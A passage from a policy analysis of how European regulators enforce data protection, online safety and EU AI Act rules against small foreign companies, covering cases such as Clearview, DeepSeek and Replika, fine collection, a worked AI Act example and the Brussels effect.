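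### Why such cases are hard to find

Few other cases of small foreign companies complying with European data protection law are well documented. Regulators publicise large fines, but compliance after a letter may never become public. The ICO listed the AggregateIQ notice in an annex to a report. Mishcon de Reya noticed it only in September 2018, more than two months after the ICO had issued it, because another data protection specialist pointed it out. The ICO later disclosed the deletion in a single paragraph of a long letter to MPs.

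The same letter suggests there may have been other cases. The ICO required those it had contacted about the Facebook data to certify that they had deleted what they held. The data appeared to have reached the University of Toronto, among other places, so some of the certificates may have come from abroad. The ICO did not publish a list of the signatories.

Luka's letters are public only because the Garante later fined the company and summarised them in its decision. If the Garante had closed the case in July 2023, when Luka reported that it had met all the conditions, outsiders would know much less about what the company had agreed to change. Published cases therefore probably make small foreign companies look more defiant than they are, though nobody can say by how much without seeing the regulators' files.

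## Why some of these companies complied and others did not

Almost none of these companies had assets in the regulator's territory that a court could seize, yet some changed their products while others ignored every letter. The table compares what each company had at stake and what happened. "No" means there is no public evidence of that outcome. DeepSeek has four rows because four authorities tried different enforcement methods on it.

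| Company | Country | Assets or representative in the territory | Need for its users | Lever | Paid | Changed conduct | Left the market | Cut off by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locatefamily.com | Unclear, US or Canada | None | Low | Dutch fine and periodic penalty | No | No | No | No |
| Clearview AI | US | None | Low | Fines and deletion orders | No, UK fine under appeal | Barely | Yes, before the fines | No |
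| 4chan | US | None | Moderate, over 7% of users | Ofcom fines | No | No | No | No |
| Ten other providers that Ofcom fined | Mostly outside the UK | Probably none in most cases | Varies | Fines | Two | At least one | Four | No |
| DeepSeek, Italian data order | China | None | Unclear, denied entering the market | Order to stop processing data | No fine | No | Partly, withdrew its app | No |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | China | Representative | High | Pause in downloads | No fine | Yes | Partly, for ten weeks | Only on government computers |
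| DeepSeek, Berlin | China | None | Unclear, app in German | Notices to Apple and Google | No fine | No | No | No, stores refused |
| DeepSeek, Italian consumer case | China | Lawyers only | Unclear, kept its website open | Case closed in return for promises | No fine | Yes | No | No |
| Clothoff | British Virgin Islands, operators hidden | None known | Unclear | Order to stop processing data | No fine | No | No | No |
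| PimEyes | Apparently Dubai | None known | Unclear | Letter from Hamburg | No fine | No | No | No |
| Luka (Replika) | US | None proven | Low | Order, conditions for return, later a fine | Under appeal | Yes, with defects | For at least five months | No |
| AggregateIQ | Canada | None | Low, work already finished | Narrow notice, plus regulators at home | No fine | Yes | Work already finished | No |

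The last column is nearly empty because Berlin was the only one of these authorities known to have asked other firms to cut a company off, and Apple and Google refused. The cases are therefore good evidence about fines and orders but poor evidence about access restriction, the enforcement method that depends least on foreign help.

### Which explanations fit

DeepSeek is the most useful comparison because the same company responded differently to different regulators. It changed its privacy practices for South Korea but refused the Berlin authority's demands, a difference that its size, nationality and lack of European assets cannot explain. The South Korean authority and Italy's competition authority settled for modest changes and let DeepSeek keep operating. The Berlin authority asked for more and could not remove the app itself.

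Size is also a poor predictor of compliance among the other companies. AggregateIQ, a small campaign contractor, deleted the data it held, while Clearview could afford to fight through three levels of British courts and has paid nothing.

Assets within a regulator's reach predict payment better than they predict conduct. There is no public record of any company named in the table paying a fine. The two providers that paid Ofcom were probably foreign, so a few companies pay without being forced. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a question about overseas providers, counts nine fined companies up to June 2026 that were based abroad or gave no location. Ofcom fined Fapello's operator in July and another pornography provider in September. If neither was among the nine, these two and the nine make up Ofcom's list of eleven. The two payers would then have to be among the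 nine, because Fapello's operator and the other pornography provider each owed far more than the £135,000 that Ofcom had collected in total. Ofcom declined to say how much the nine had paid because the law bars it from disclosing information about particular businesses.

DeepSeek is the only company in the table that appointed a representative. It did so in South Korea, at about the time it decided to work with the regulator. Sator and Mätzler's *Commentary on Dutch DPA's fine for not appointing an EU representative* quotes a barrister's argument in an English case that "the bad guys do not appoint Article 27 representatives". The judge called an appointment "a signal of good intent".

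A valuable market gives a regulator leverage only if the company could lose access to it. DeepSeek could not add Korean app users while downloads were paused. Nobody has cut off 4chan's British users, so 4chan has lost little by refusing Ofcom. Luka does not fit this explanation, since it changed its product everywhere although few of its users were Italian.

Pressure from a company's home country seems to work, as AggregateIQ's cooperation and Clearview's filters for Illinois suggest. It is not necessary, though, because DeepSeek and Luka made changes without any sign that a regulator at home had asked for them.

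The clearest difference between the companies that complied and those that did not is how much compliance required of them. Those that complied added warnings, translated documents, rebuilt registration pages and deleted 397 names and email addresses. Clearview would have had to give up much of its database, and Clothoff would have lost most of its business if it had required consent from the people in the photographs. AggregateIQ fits the same pattern, as it appealed against the broad British notice and accepted the narrow one.

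Two companies refused requests that looked easy to meet. Locatefamily.com could have hired a representative for much less than its €525,000 fine, and 4chan could have sent Ofcom a written risk assessment. But a European contact would have brought more deletion requests to Locatefamily.com, which publishes people's addresses. 4chan objected on principle and gained publicity from refusing. A dozen cases are too few to show how much a company's decision depended on the burden of complying, its operator's temperament, or whether the operator was hiding.

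Business customers can also push a foreign company to comply. Bell, in *The 'hidden obligation' rides again!*, argues that more foreign companies appointed GDPR representatives in the early 2020s because European firms had begun checking their suppliers more closely, not as a direct result of enforcement. Bell has a commercial interest because his company sells representative services, but that would normally give him a reason to emphasise fines. Few of the companies in the table sold to European businesses, which may be one reason they ended up in a regulator's files.

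### A simple model of the choice

The following model uses invented figures for illustration. A foreign company earns a yearly profit V from a country's users, before the yearly cost C of complying with that country's law. If the company ignores the law, it loses a share q of V because other firms restrict access to it. It also faces a fine F with probability p each year, and the authorities collect a share r of that fine.

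- Complying leaves the company with V − C.
- Ignoring the law leaves it with (1 − q)V − prF.

Ignoring the law therefore pays better when C > qV + prF.

Suppose V is €60,000, C is €40,000 and r is zero because the company has nothing that the authorities can reach, so the size of the fine makes no difference. If a weak block costs the company a tenth of its profit (q = 0.1), it loses €6,000 and saves €40,000 by ignoring the law. If q is 0.7, it loses €42,000 and is €2,000 better off complying. Complying becomes the better choice once q exceeds C divided by V, which is two thirds here.

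Collecting a small share of fines barely changes this. Ofcom has collected about 2% of the value of its fines. With r at 0.02 and q at 0.1, the expected fine before collection, pF, would have to reach €1.7 million a year to make up the remaining €34,000, for example through a one-in-ten chance each year of a €17 million fine.

Lowering the cost of compliance, C, can work as well as strengthening the block. If C falls to €5,000, the threshold drops from two thirds to one twelfth, and even the weak block is enough. The Italian-language warnings that DeepSeek promised to add are an example of cheap compliance. If C is greater than V, as is probably the case for Clothoff, even a complete block cannot make complying profitable.

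The model does not easily explain why companies leave. When r is zero, ignoring the law earns at least as much as leaving, which earns nothing. Yet four of the providers that Ofcom fined blocked British users. They may have worried about arrest on a trip to Britain, legal bills, or a debt that would complicate selling the business, or they may not have wanted to break the law.

The model also treats q as known, whereas a real owner has to guess whether a court will order a block and how many users will get round it. It leaves out reputation, pressure from a home regulator and the chance that other countries will copy the order. It counts the cost of a change against only one market, although Luka's age checks also served its users elsewhere. It has no term for any benefit from defying a regulator, which 4chan seems to get.

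### Unpaid fines and uncollectable fines

Ireland's data protection authority collects an even smaller share of its fines than Ofcom does, although the biggest companies it fines have subsidiaries in Ireland. Ofcom's low collection rate may therefore not be a result of pursuing companies abroad. The Irish authority supervises many American technology groups because their European headquarters are in Ireland. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), it had levied about €4.5 billion by September 2026 and received barely €20 million, which is less than half of one per cent.

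The main reason is that Irish fines have to go through the courts before the authority can collect them. The authority must ask a court to confirm a fine even if the company does not appeal, and if the company does appeal, the authority cannot collect anything until the case ends. In November 2026, for example, Google's Irish company challenged a €403 million fine over location data (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

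The share of fines paid is higher by number than by value. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had collected 21 of the 35 fines it listed in April 2026. None of the other 14 had been confirmed, as 12 were under appeal and two were awaiting confirmation in court. Meta had paid €17 million, and the other 20 payments came to about €3 million, mostly from Irish public bodies and smaller organisations. Asked in January whether it considered any of its fines "uncollectable", the authority said it did not, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

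The unpaid fines on companies without European assets need the same sorting:

- **Under appeal:** Luka's €5 million fine in Italy and Clearview's £7.5 million fine in the UK. Nobody can yet say whether the companies would pay if they lost.
- **Not yet due:** some of Ofcom's newest fines. Ferguson (2026), in *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies*, reported these on 30 November, and Ofcom (2026) says that it must allow at least 28 days for payment.
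- **Final or overdue, with nothing to seize:** Clearview's €30.5 million Dutch fine, 4chan's British fines and, as far as anyone outside the Dutch authority can tell, Locatefamily.com's fine.

Only the last group is evidence that a fine cannot be collected.

A pending fine may never become payable. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court set aside Amazon's €746 million fine and sent the case back to the regulator, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026). According to the trade publication PPC Land, 40% of GDPR fines have been annulled by courts or are being challenged by companies. Appeals can also delay payment. WhatsApp's €225 million Irish fine, imposed in August 2021, was still under appeal in April 2026. If a large company loses, however, it has a bank account that the authority can reach.

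The law firm CMS recorded 2,685 GDPR fines with complete details by 1 March 2026, worth €6.11 billion. *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, gives a total of €7.1 billion up to January, including about €1.2 billion from the latest year. The difference probably comes mostly from the Amazon fine and from French penalties under other privacy rules, which DLA Piper could not always separate out.

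Both totals mostly reflect fines on large companies. A few enormous fines raise CMS's average to €2.28 million, far above what a small business would normally face. Clearview's EU penalties, Luka's fine and Locatefamily.com's add up to about €106 million, less than 2% of CMS's total. Most cases also end without a fine, as noyb reports in *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*.

### What the published cases leave out

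Most small foreign actors never hear from a regulator. If the 100,000 or so companies that Ofcom regulates shared its fines equally, each would owe about £70. In the model, p is so small for an ordinary company that the expected fine would be trivial even if Ofcom collected every fine in full. But Ofcom chooses its targets, so the risk is much higher for a pornography site without age checks than for a knitting forum.

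Regulators choose which cases to pursue partly because cases take a lot of work. According to Sator and Mätzler, ten data protection authorities took part in the investigation of Locatefamily.com, but the resulting fine remains uncollected. Luxembourg's authority did not issue an order against Apollo or RocketReach. Cases like Luxembourg's never enter the fine statistics, so the totals understate how often European law fails to reach a foreign company.

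Companies that comply quietly are also missing from the list of fined providers. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) describes sites that blocked the UK or added age checks after staff contacted them, before any formal investigation. The sites carried material about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or graphic violence. Howse (2026), in *Seven harmful-content sites block UK access following Ofcom scrutiny*, reports that seven blocked the UK, two added age checks and three received warning letters after failing to engage. Nine of the twelve responded without a fine, compared with at least five of the eleven providers that Ofcom fined. Seven of those nine blocked the UK rather than check ages, which suggests that British visitors were worth less to them than the cost and trouble of the checks.

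SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* reports that two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, stayed in the UK market and installed software that compares uploaded files with known images of child sexual abuse, and that Ofcom took no further action.

Some companies also change after a regulator acts against somebody else. On 31 December 2021 France's authority, the CNIL, ruled against Google's cookie banner. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) checked whether websites offered a "Reject" option. It found that 16% more websites in France complied by March 2022 and another 22% by September, after Google had announced a redesign. Some of those sites may have been copying Google or using the same banner software, and the CNIL could presumably have enforced its rules against most of them directly. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals,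 61.5% said that fines on other organisations would influence their own company's compliance. Those respondents work for organisations with privacy staff, which few small foreign actors have.

There is some evidence that distance weakens compliance. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on data rights, reports that European websites tend to comply with the GDPR more than others. It also cites a study that found a privacy policy on only 16% of 6,843 pornographic websites. Many of Ofcom's cases involve such sites, so its low collection rate may partly reflect the kind of site it pursues.

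The duty to appoint a representative should be easier to measure, because a company has to name its representative in its privacy notice. Sator and Mätzler say the "vast majority" of foreign companies without a European establishment have not appointed one, but they give no figures, and Mätzler's firm sells representative services. Guamán, Ferrer and colleagues (2021) come closest to a count in *Automating the GDPR Compliance Assessment for Cross-border Personal Data Transfers*. In the summer of 2020, they ran 10,080 of the most popular free Android apps in Spain for ten minutes each, recorded where the apps sent personal data, and used software to read their privacy policies.

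In one study, 758 apps sent data to the developer's own servers outside the EU, and only 248 of these, about a third, named a representative or another responsible company in the EU. This is a rough guide to how many foreign companies obey the rule. Some of the apps may have come from European firms that use American servers and do not need a representative. But popular apps are more likely than obscure ones to have had legal advice, so the share among small foreign developers could be well below a third. A better estimate would need a sample of small foreign services that target people in Europe, and nobody appears to have published one.

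## How the EU AI Act would be enforced against a small foreign provider

The AI Act has almost no enforcement record against small foreign providers, because its strictest duties do not apply yet. An invented company can illustrate how a case would run. It has five staff, an annual turnover of €600,000, and no office or assets in the EU. It sells an online tool that ranks job applicants' CVs, built on a language model rented from a larger developer. Thirty employers in the EU each pay €10,000 a year for the tool, so half the company's turnover comes from the EU.

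### Whether the Act covers the company

The company is a provider because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the amended Act, supplying a system for use in the EU in the course of business counts as putting it on the market. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so one employer in Portugal would be enough.

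The answer would be less clear if the company sold only to an American firm whose Paris office used the rankings. The Act also applies when a system's output is used in the EU, and Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes this as an open-ended risk for small providers abroad. The European Commission has said in guidelines on the Act's transparency duties that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself trigger them. But according to the law firm, it is unclear how a provider would prove that a use was unauthorised, and other Commission guidance suggests that a line in the terms of service may not be enough.

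The company might also argue that its tool is ordinary software. The Commission's guidelines leave basic data processing and simple prediction systems outside the definition of AI, so a program that only counts keywords in a CV might not be covered. But Slaughter and May considers anything that uses a large language model almost certainly covered, so the argument would probably fail for this company.

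The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components in products such as machinery or systems for uses listed in Annex III. According to the National Law Review, those uses include employment, education and credit assessment. A provider can claim an exception for a listed use if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the exception never covers a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by their suitability for a job is almost certainly profiling.

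If the company claimed the exception anyway, it would have to write down its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. An authority that disagreed could require the company to comply in full, and could fine it if it had misclassified the tool to avoid the rules.

### When the duties start

The July 2026 amendments moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems.

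A high-risk system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the Act's duties for high-risk systems only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act does not define a significant change. Correcting the spelling in a menu presumably would not count, but replacing the language model that produces the system's rankings might. A foreign developer therefore has a reason to launch before the deadline and change as little as possible afterwards, though few software companies can go long without updating a product.

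Providers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. The rest of this example assumes that the company redesigns its tool in 2028 and has to meet the duties in full.

### What the company would have to do

Before selling the redesigned tool, the company would have to identify and reduce its risks, including discrimination against groups of applicants. It would also have to write technical documentation and check that the training and test data were relevant and representative. The tool would need to keep logs and allow a person to oversee its decisions.

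The company would also need a quality management system, with written procedures covering the 13 subjects listed in Article 17, from testing and data management to the security of supplies. Authorities must take the company's size into account, but they cannot accept a lower level of protection. Five people could probably write the procedures in a few weeks, but testing the rankings properly would take longer and require data on real applicants.

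Employment tools do not need an outside assessor. The company checks the tool's compliance itself, signs a declaration of conformity, displays the CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU rules) and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. A dishonest provider could do the paperwork without the testing and might not be caught before the first sale.

Afterwards the provider would have to monitor how the tool performed, keep its documentation for ten years, and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking system that illegally disadvantaged women could be reportable even if nobody was physically hurt.

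#### The authorised representative

Under Article 22, the company would have to appoint an authorised representative before offering the tool in the EU. Authorities can write to the representative instead of the company, which would avoid the delivery problems that Greece and Italy had with Clearview.

A representative also has more to lose under the AI Act than under the GDPR, because authorities can fine it for failing in its own duties. If the provider seems to be breaking the Act, the representative must end the arrangement and explain why to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale.

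That should make representatives more careful about whom they accept. A five-person company with incomplete documentation may struggle to find one or have to pay more.

### What its customers and suppliers must check

Product safety law relies on the companies between a foreign manufacturer and its customers. The AI Act copies this arrangement, but a tool sold directly over the internet may have no such companies:

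| Who | What they must check before supplying or using the tool | Role in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | Conformity assessment, documentation, CE mark, declaration, instructions and appointment of a representative | None, because employers buy directly |
| Distributor | CE mark, declaration, instructions and some other provider and importer duties | None, unless a European reseller joins in |
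| Public authority as employer | Registration in the EU database | Perhaps a few of the 30 customers |
| Private employer | None of these formalities | Most of the 30 customers |

An importer is someone in the EU who puts a foreign company's system on the market. An employer that buys the tool for its own recruitment is probably not an importer, because it does not supply the tool to anyone. A European reseller would have to make the distributor's checks, and if it sold the tool under its own brand, it would take on the provider's duties. In either case, the authority would have a company in the EU that it could act against.

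Public authorities must not use a high-risk system that they find is missing from the database. This is a useful check that a town hall can make in minutes. Private employers have no matching duty and could lawfully buy the tool without looking for a CE mark or asking who the provider's representative was.

But private employers have their own duties as deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, monitor its results and tell applicants that they are using it. Rejected applicants can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. These duties would be hard to meet without proper instructions from the provider, so careful buyers have a reason to ask for the paperwork anyway.

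Those buyers also face larger fines than the company does. A retailer with a turnover of €200 million could pay up to €15 million for breaking its duties as a deployer, and it has shops and bank accounts in the EU. Its lawyers may therefore do more to make the company comply than a regulator's letter would. A ten-person employer faces a much lower maximum and is less likely to have a lawyer who reads the Act.

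The supplier of the language model may also ask the company about its compliance. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical help the company needs to comply. Authorities can fine breaches of this duty, and the largest model suppliers have European subsidiaries. A supplier could stop serving a customer that sells a high-risk tool without a representative, though the Act does not expressly require it to.

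### Which authority would act

National market surveillance authorities would supervise the company, because it uses another developer's model. If it had trained its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office would supervise the tool as well as the model.

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but many were late. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for eight of the 27 countries in April 2026. Those in Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania were final, while Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain still had to adopt their decisions. France, Germany and the Netherlands had no entry.

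The list is a rough guide to readiness. Unlisted countries may have appointed authorities without notifying a contact point, and some have probably caught up since April. Even listed countries may lack inspectors who can test a ranking system, though the postponement gives governments until December 2027 to hire them for cases like this one.

An authority would probably learn about the company from someone in Europe. Anyone, including a rejected applicant, can submit a complaint. An employer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider and the authority, and must file the incident report itself if it cannot reach the provider. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the tool if the documentation is insufficient.

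The authority can demand the company's documentation, its training data and, in some cases, its source code, but a company that ignores letters will not provide these. The authority could instead test the tool from outside, for example by submitting pairs of CVs identical except for the applicant's name or sex. The Act allows authorities to carry out some inspections remotely and obtain samples that way, which for an online service could mean buying a subscription.

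### If the company does not reply

Suppose the Latvian authority finds that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, and that the company has not done the required testing. Article 79 sets out what follows:

1. The authority orders the company to correct the tool, withdraw it or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
2. If the company does nothing, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the tool in Latvia, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
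3. The other countries and the Commission have three months to object.
4. If nobody objects, the Act treats the measure as justified, and authorities in the other member states must take appropriate restrictive measures too.

The tool could therefore face restrictions across the EU about four months after the Latvian order, even if the company never responded. If another country objected, the Commission would have up to six months from the notification to decide. The GDPR cases had no comparable mechanism, and Clearview faced separate decisions in several countries.

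Article 83 provides a quicker route for missing formalities. An authority that finds no CE mark, registration, documentation or representative must tell the provider to correct this. If the provider does not, the authority must restrict the tool, ban it or have it withdrawn. The Dutch authority could fine Locatefamily.com for having no representative, but the website stayed open. Under the AI Act, a company can lose its right to sell for the same omission. But Article 83 does not include the procedure for extending a ban to other countries, so each country's authority might have to repeat the work.

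To work in practice, a ban must reach the employers who use the tool. The Act's definition of a recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use, and the Act counts deployers, such as these employers, among the "operators" whom authorities can supervise. An authority could therefore probably order employers in its own country to stop using the tool, and they would have good reason to obey.

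The authority would first have to identify the company's customers. The customer list is on the company's computers abroad, and the Act does not require private employers to register their use of the tool. The authority could look for customers named on the company's website, ask employers' associations or publish a warning. It might find 20 of the 30 customers this way and miss the small firms that never read such warnings.

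Authorities can also take the stronger step of having access to a website restricted if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. This power comes from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which the AI Act extends to AI systems. Restricting access would stop most employers from logging in. Whether a biased ranking tool poses a serious enough risk will have to be decided in the first such case.

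### A maximum fine of €18,000

Under Article 99, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover. The 2026 amendments kept this rule and extended it, except for banned practices, to somewhat larger companies. At a turnover of €600,000 the maximums are:

| Breach | General maximum | Maximum for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €42,000 |
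| Duties of providers of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €18,000 |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €6,000 |

Selling an untested CV tool would carry a maximum fine of €18,000. The maximum would be €42,000 if the company added a banned feature, such as software that infers workers' emotions from video for reasons other than health or safety. Breaking the ban on non-consensual sexual images carries the same €42,000 maximum.

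Article 99 of the Act does not limit the lower cap on fines to European companies, and the definition of a small firm depends on its size. An authority might still argue that foreign firms should not benefit, because the preamble to the amendments explains the treatment of small firms by their role in the EU economy.

Several countries could each fine the company up to the lower cap, and ten fines at the maximum would come to €180,000. A total that high is unlikely because authorities have to take into account what others have already imposed for the same breach. The cap also depends on the company's turnover, which an authority may not know if the company never answers. An official might have to estimate it from prices and customer numbers.

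It is also unclear which fine would apply if the company's only breach was not appointing a representative. Article 99 mentions the "obligations of authorised representatives" under Article 22, which seems to mean the representative's own duties and not the provider's duty to appoint one. Member states can set penalties for any breach of the Act, so the fine may vary between countries.

#### What it would cost to collect

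Collecting an €18,000 fine abroad would probably cost more than the fine itself. At an assumed rate of €300 an hour, €18,000 would pay for 60 hours of a lawyer's time. The authority would need to have the decision translated, deliver it properly, hire local lawyers and perhaps argue an appeal. American courts would also very probably refuse to collect the fine, because it is a foreign penalty.

A sensible authority would not try to collect the fine. It might still impose one, because the decision would warn employers and leave the company with a debt that could complicate a later sale or a move into Europe. But the €18,000 fine is only 6% of the €300,000 the company earns from European customers each year. Even if the company were certain to pay, the fine would matter less to it than losing three of its 30 customers.

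Claiming the costs of the investigation might be more worthwhile. EU market surveillance law lets authorities recover costs from companies whose products break the rules, and testing a ranking system could easily cost more than €18,000. It is also easier to argue that costs are not a punishment, as the Alberta regulator's case against Ryckman showed.

The low cap on fines is defensible, though it is a weak threat. A five-person firm that made an honest mistake should not face a €15 million fine, and a higher cap would not make fines easier to collect. But the same cap protects firms that deliberately ignore the rules. The authority's best option against those firms is to cut them off from their customers.

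### How software differs from other products

The AI Act takes much of its enforcement system from the rules for toys, machines and electrical goods. The nearest precedent for the CV company is small foreign sellers on online marketplaces, which can also sell directly to Europeans without a local importer. Comparing the two helps show where enforcement may fail.

Customs officers can open a parcel containing a toy when it enters the EU, and an authority can seize stock in a European warehouse. These physical checks work even when the seller is anonymous, but they can't be used on the CV tool, because the employer opens a web page and the company sends back a ranked list from a server abroad.

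It is also harder to prove that the CV company's tool discriminates than that a toy contains a banned chemical. A laboratory can test the toy, and the next one from the same batch should give the same result. The tool's rankings may differ between a bank and a restaurant chain, and the company can change its software overnight, so a new version may behave differently from the one the authority tested.

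Regulators can stop the use of subscription software more easily than the use of a physical product, because a subscription needs a continuing connection between the company and its customer. If the company's website is blocked or an employer cancels its subscription, the tool stops working for that employer at once. A consumer who bought a dangerous toy may keep it for years after a ban, and employers could likewise keep using a high-risk tool that they run from downloaded files.

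Some business software reaches customers through online stores that sell add-ons for larger recruitment systems. A store's operator often has a European subsidiary, and an authority could also ask the operator to stop offering the CV tool. The store would have to check for a CE mark beforehand only if it legally counted as a distributor, which would depend on its part in the sale.

Nobody can yet measure how many AI systems from small foreign companies break the high-risk rules, because the rules do not apply until December 2027. Even then, authorities will find some breaches far more easily than others, because they can search the database for a missing registration in a morning but could spend months testing a single ranking system. Early enforcement statistics may therefore mainly reflect missing paperwork.

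### A small foreign developer of a general-purpose model

The rules change if the five-person company develops a language model instead of a CV tool. Only the Commission can supervise the duties that come with a general-purpose model. Those duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

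A developer of a general-purpose model must:

- write technical documentation for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 54 also requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before it offers the model there.

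Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use, are exempt from the documentation duties and do not need a representative. They still have to adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. Open release therefore removes much of the burden on a small developer, but it also leaves the AI Office without a representative in the EU to write to.

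The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whose providers must also carry out safety evaluations, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which is more computing than most five-person firms could afford.

The computing threshold may miss some capable models from small firms, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation that takes far less computing. Slaughter and May note that the Commission's guidelines do not count the computing used to train the larger model. The Commission can still designate the small model as a systemic risk on other evidence, if it learns about the model.

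#### What the AI Office can do

Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can request documents from the developer, evaluate the model, and ask the developer to make changes or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers apply wherever the company is headquartered, and refusing an information request is itself grounds for a fine, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

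All of these requests go to the developer or its representative. For the CV tool, the authority can carry out part of the procedure without the company by acting through European employers and sellers. The rules on general-purpose models have no equivalent for a developer that does not answer, so the Commission would have to rely on other powers against European businesses that use the model. As with DeepSeek's open models, a recall would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

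The fines are also calculated differently. Article 101 allows up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with no lower cap for small companies. A developer with an annual turnover of €600,000 could in theory be fined 25 times that amount. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce them, so the Commission could not reasonably impose the maximum on such a firm.

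The contrast is odd if the developer also sells a chatbot built on its own model. The AI Office supervises both, but the lower cap would limit the fine for most breaches involving the chatbot to €18,000. To make the developer comply, the AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, here about €82 a day. A breach concerning the underlying model would still have the €15 million ceiling.

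The AI Office can also accept promises from the developer about the chatbot, make them binding and close the case. This resembles the agreement that DeepSeek reached with Italy's competition authority. It may be the most useful power against a small company that wants to stay in Europe, though the developer would first have to answer the AI Office's letters.

#### The first requests

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. It sent them to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models posed systemic risks. Mätzler, whose firm, Prighter, represents such providers, writes that the AI Office had been very cooperative before August and now expects providers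 to have their documentation ready and a representative in place.

The recipients' names do not appear to be public, so no provider without a European presence is publicly known to have received a request. Some of the companies that the AI Office deals with may have no European presence, since a model developer with its own European subsidiary would have less need to hire a firm like Prighter. But a foreign company that has hired a representative has already decided to cooperate to some extent. A request to a developer that had ignored Article 54 would be a better test of enforcement, and there is no public sign of one.

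The AI Office has limited capacity to look for such developers. The unit with the new powers over general-purpose models had 36 people when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It also has to supervise OpenAI, Anthropic and the other large developers, whose models reach many more Europeans and pose greater risks. Spending several months on a five-person firm would be hard to justify unless its model was unusually dangerous.

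The AI Office may learn of small developers through complaints. It has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and one for companies that build on other developers' models. Those companies have a direct interest in reporting a developer that refuses to supply documentation, because they may need it to comply themselves. But their own products depend on that developer's model, so many may prefer to switch to another model without reporting it.

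## How far the Brussels effect reaches small AI developers

The AI Office can write to only a few developers, so the AI Act's influence on the rest depends on whether they follow it unprompted. *The Brussels Effect*, a 2012 article by Columbia law professor Anu Bradford that she later expanded into a book, gives the best-known reason why they might. A company that sells in many countries has to meet the EU's rules for its European customers. If those rules are the strictest, and making one version that meets them is cheaper than making several, the company will sell that version everywhere, and the rules will spread without the EU enforcing them abroad.

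Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, imagines a company that sells plastic widgets in two neighbouring countries, one of which starts to require steel. The company can make both kinds, leave the stricter country or switch entirely to steel. Only the switch to steel is a Brussels effect. Small foreign actors can also ignore the law and keep selling plastic widgets in the stricter country, an option Frankenreiter mentions only in a footnote.

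### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels effect are a large market, regulatory capacity, strict standards, "inelastic" targets that cannot move away to escape the rules, and "nondivisibility", meaning that separate versions for separate markets would be impractical or too expensive. All five often hold for large exporters but may not hold for a small AI developer abroad.

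A developer's incentive to stay in the EU depends on its own sales there, however large the market is. The invented CV company earns half its turnover in the EU and would want to stay, but a developer with 2% of its users in Europe can give them up.

Regulatory capacity covers both the expertise to write good rules and the power to punish companies that break them. The EU has the expertise, but it can rarely collect fines from companies without European assets.

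The AI Act is stricter than the law in most developers' home countries, but its strictness varies by product. A firm selling software that sorts holiday photos has almost no duties under the Act, so it has little EU compliance to extend to customers elsewhere.

European consumers are inelastic targets because they stay in Europe, so a company can't escape consumer rules by moving its headquarters. It can still avoid them by leaving the European market. A car maker that did so would write off dealers and perhaps factories, while a small developer only has to block European internet addresses.

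Whether a developer can comply with a rule only in Europe depends on what the rule regulates. A developer can easily show a warning or switch off a feature for European visitors alone. Using different training data for Europe is much harder, because it may mean training a second model. But most small developers don't choose the training data, because they rent or adapt a model that another company trained. Even when a separate European version is easy to make, a small team may prefer to maintain one product, as Luka apparently did when it put age checks on Replika's registration pages everywhere.

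### Who got the GDPR's protections outside Europe

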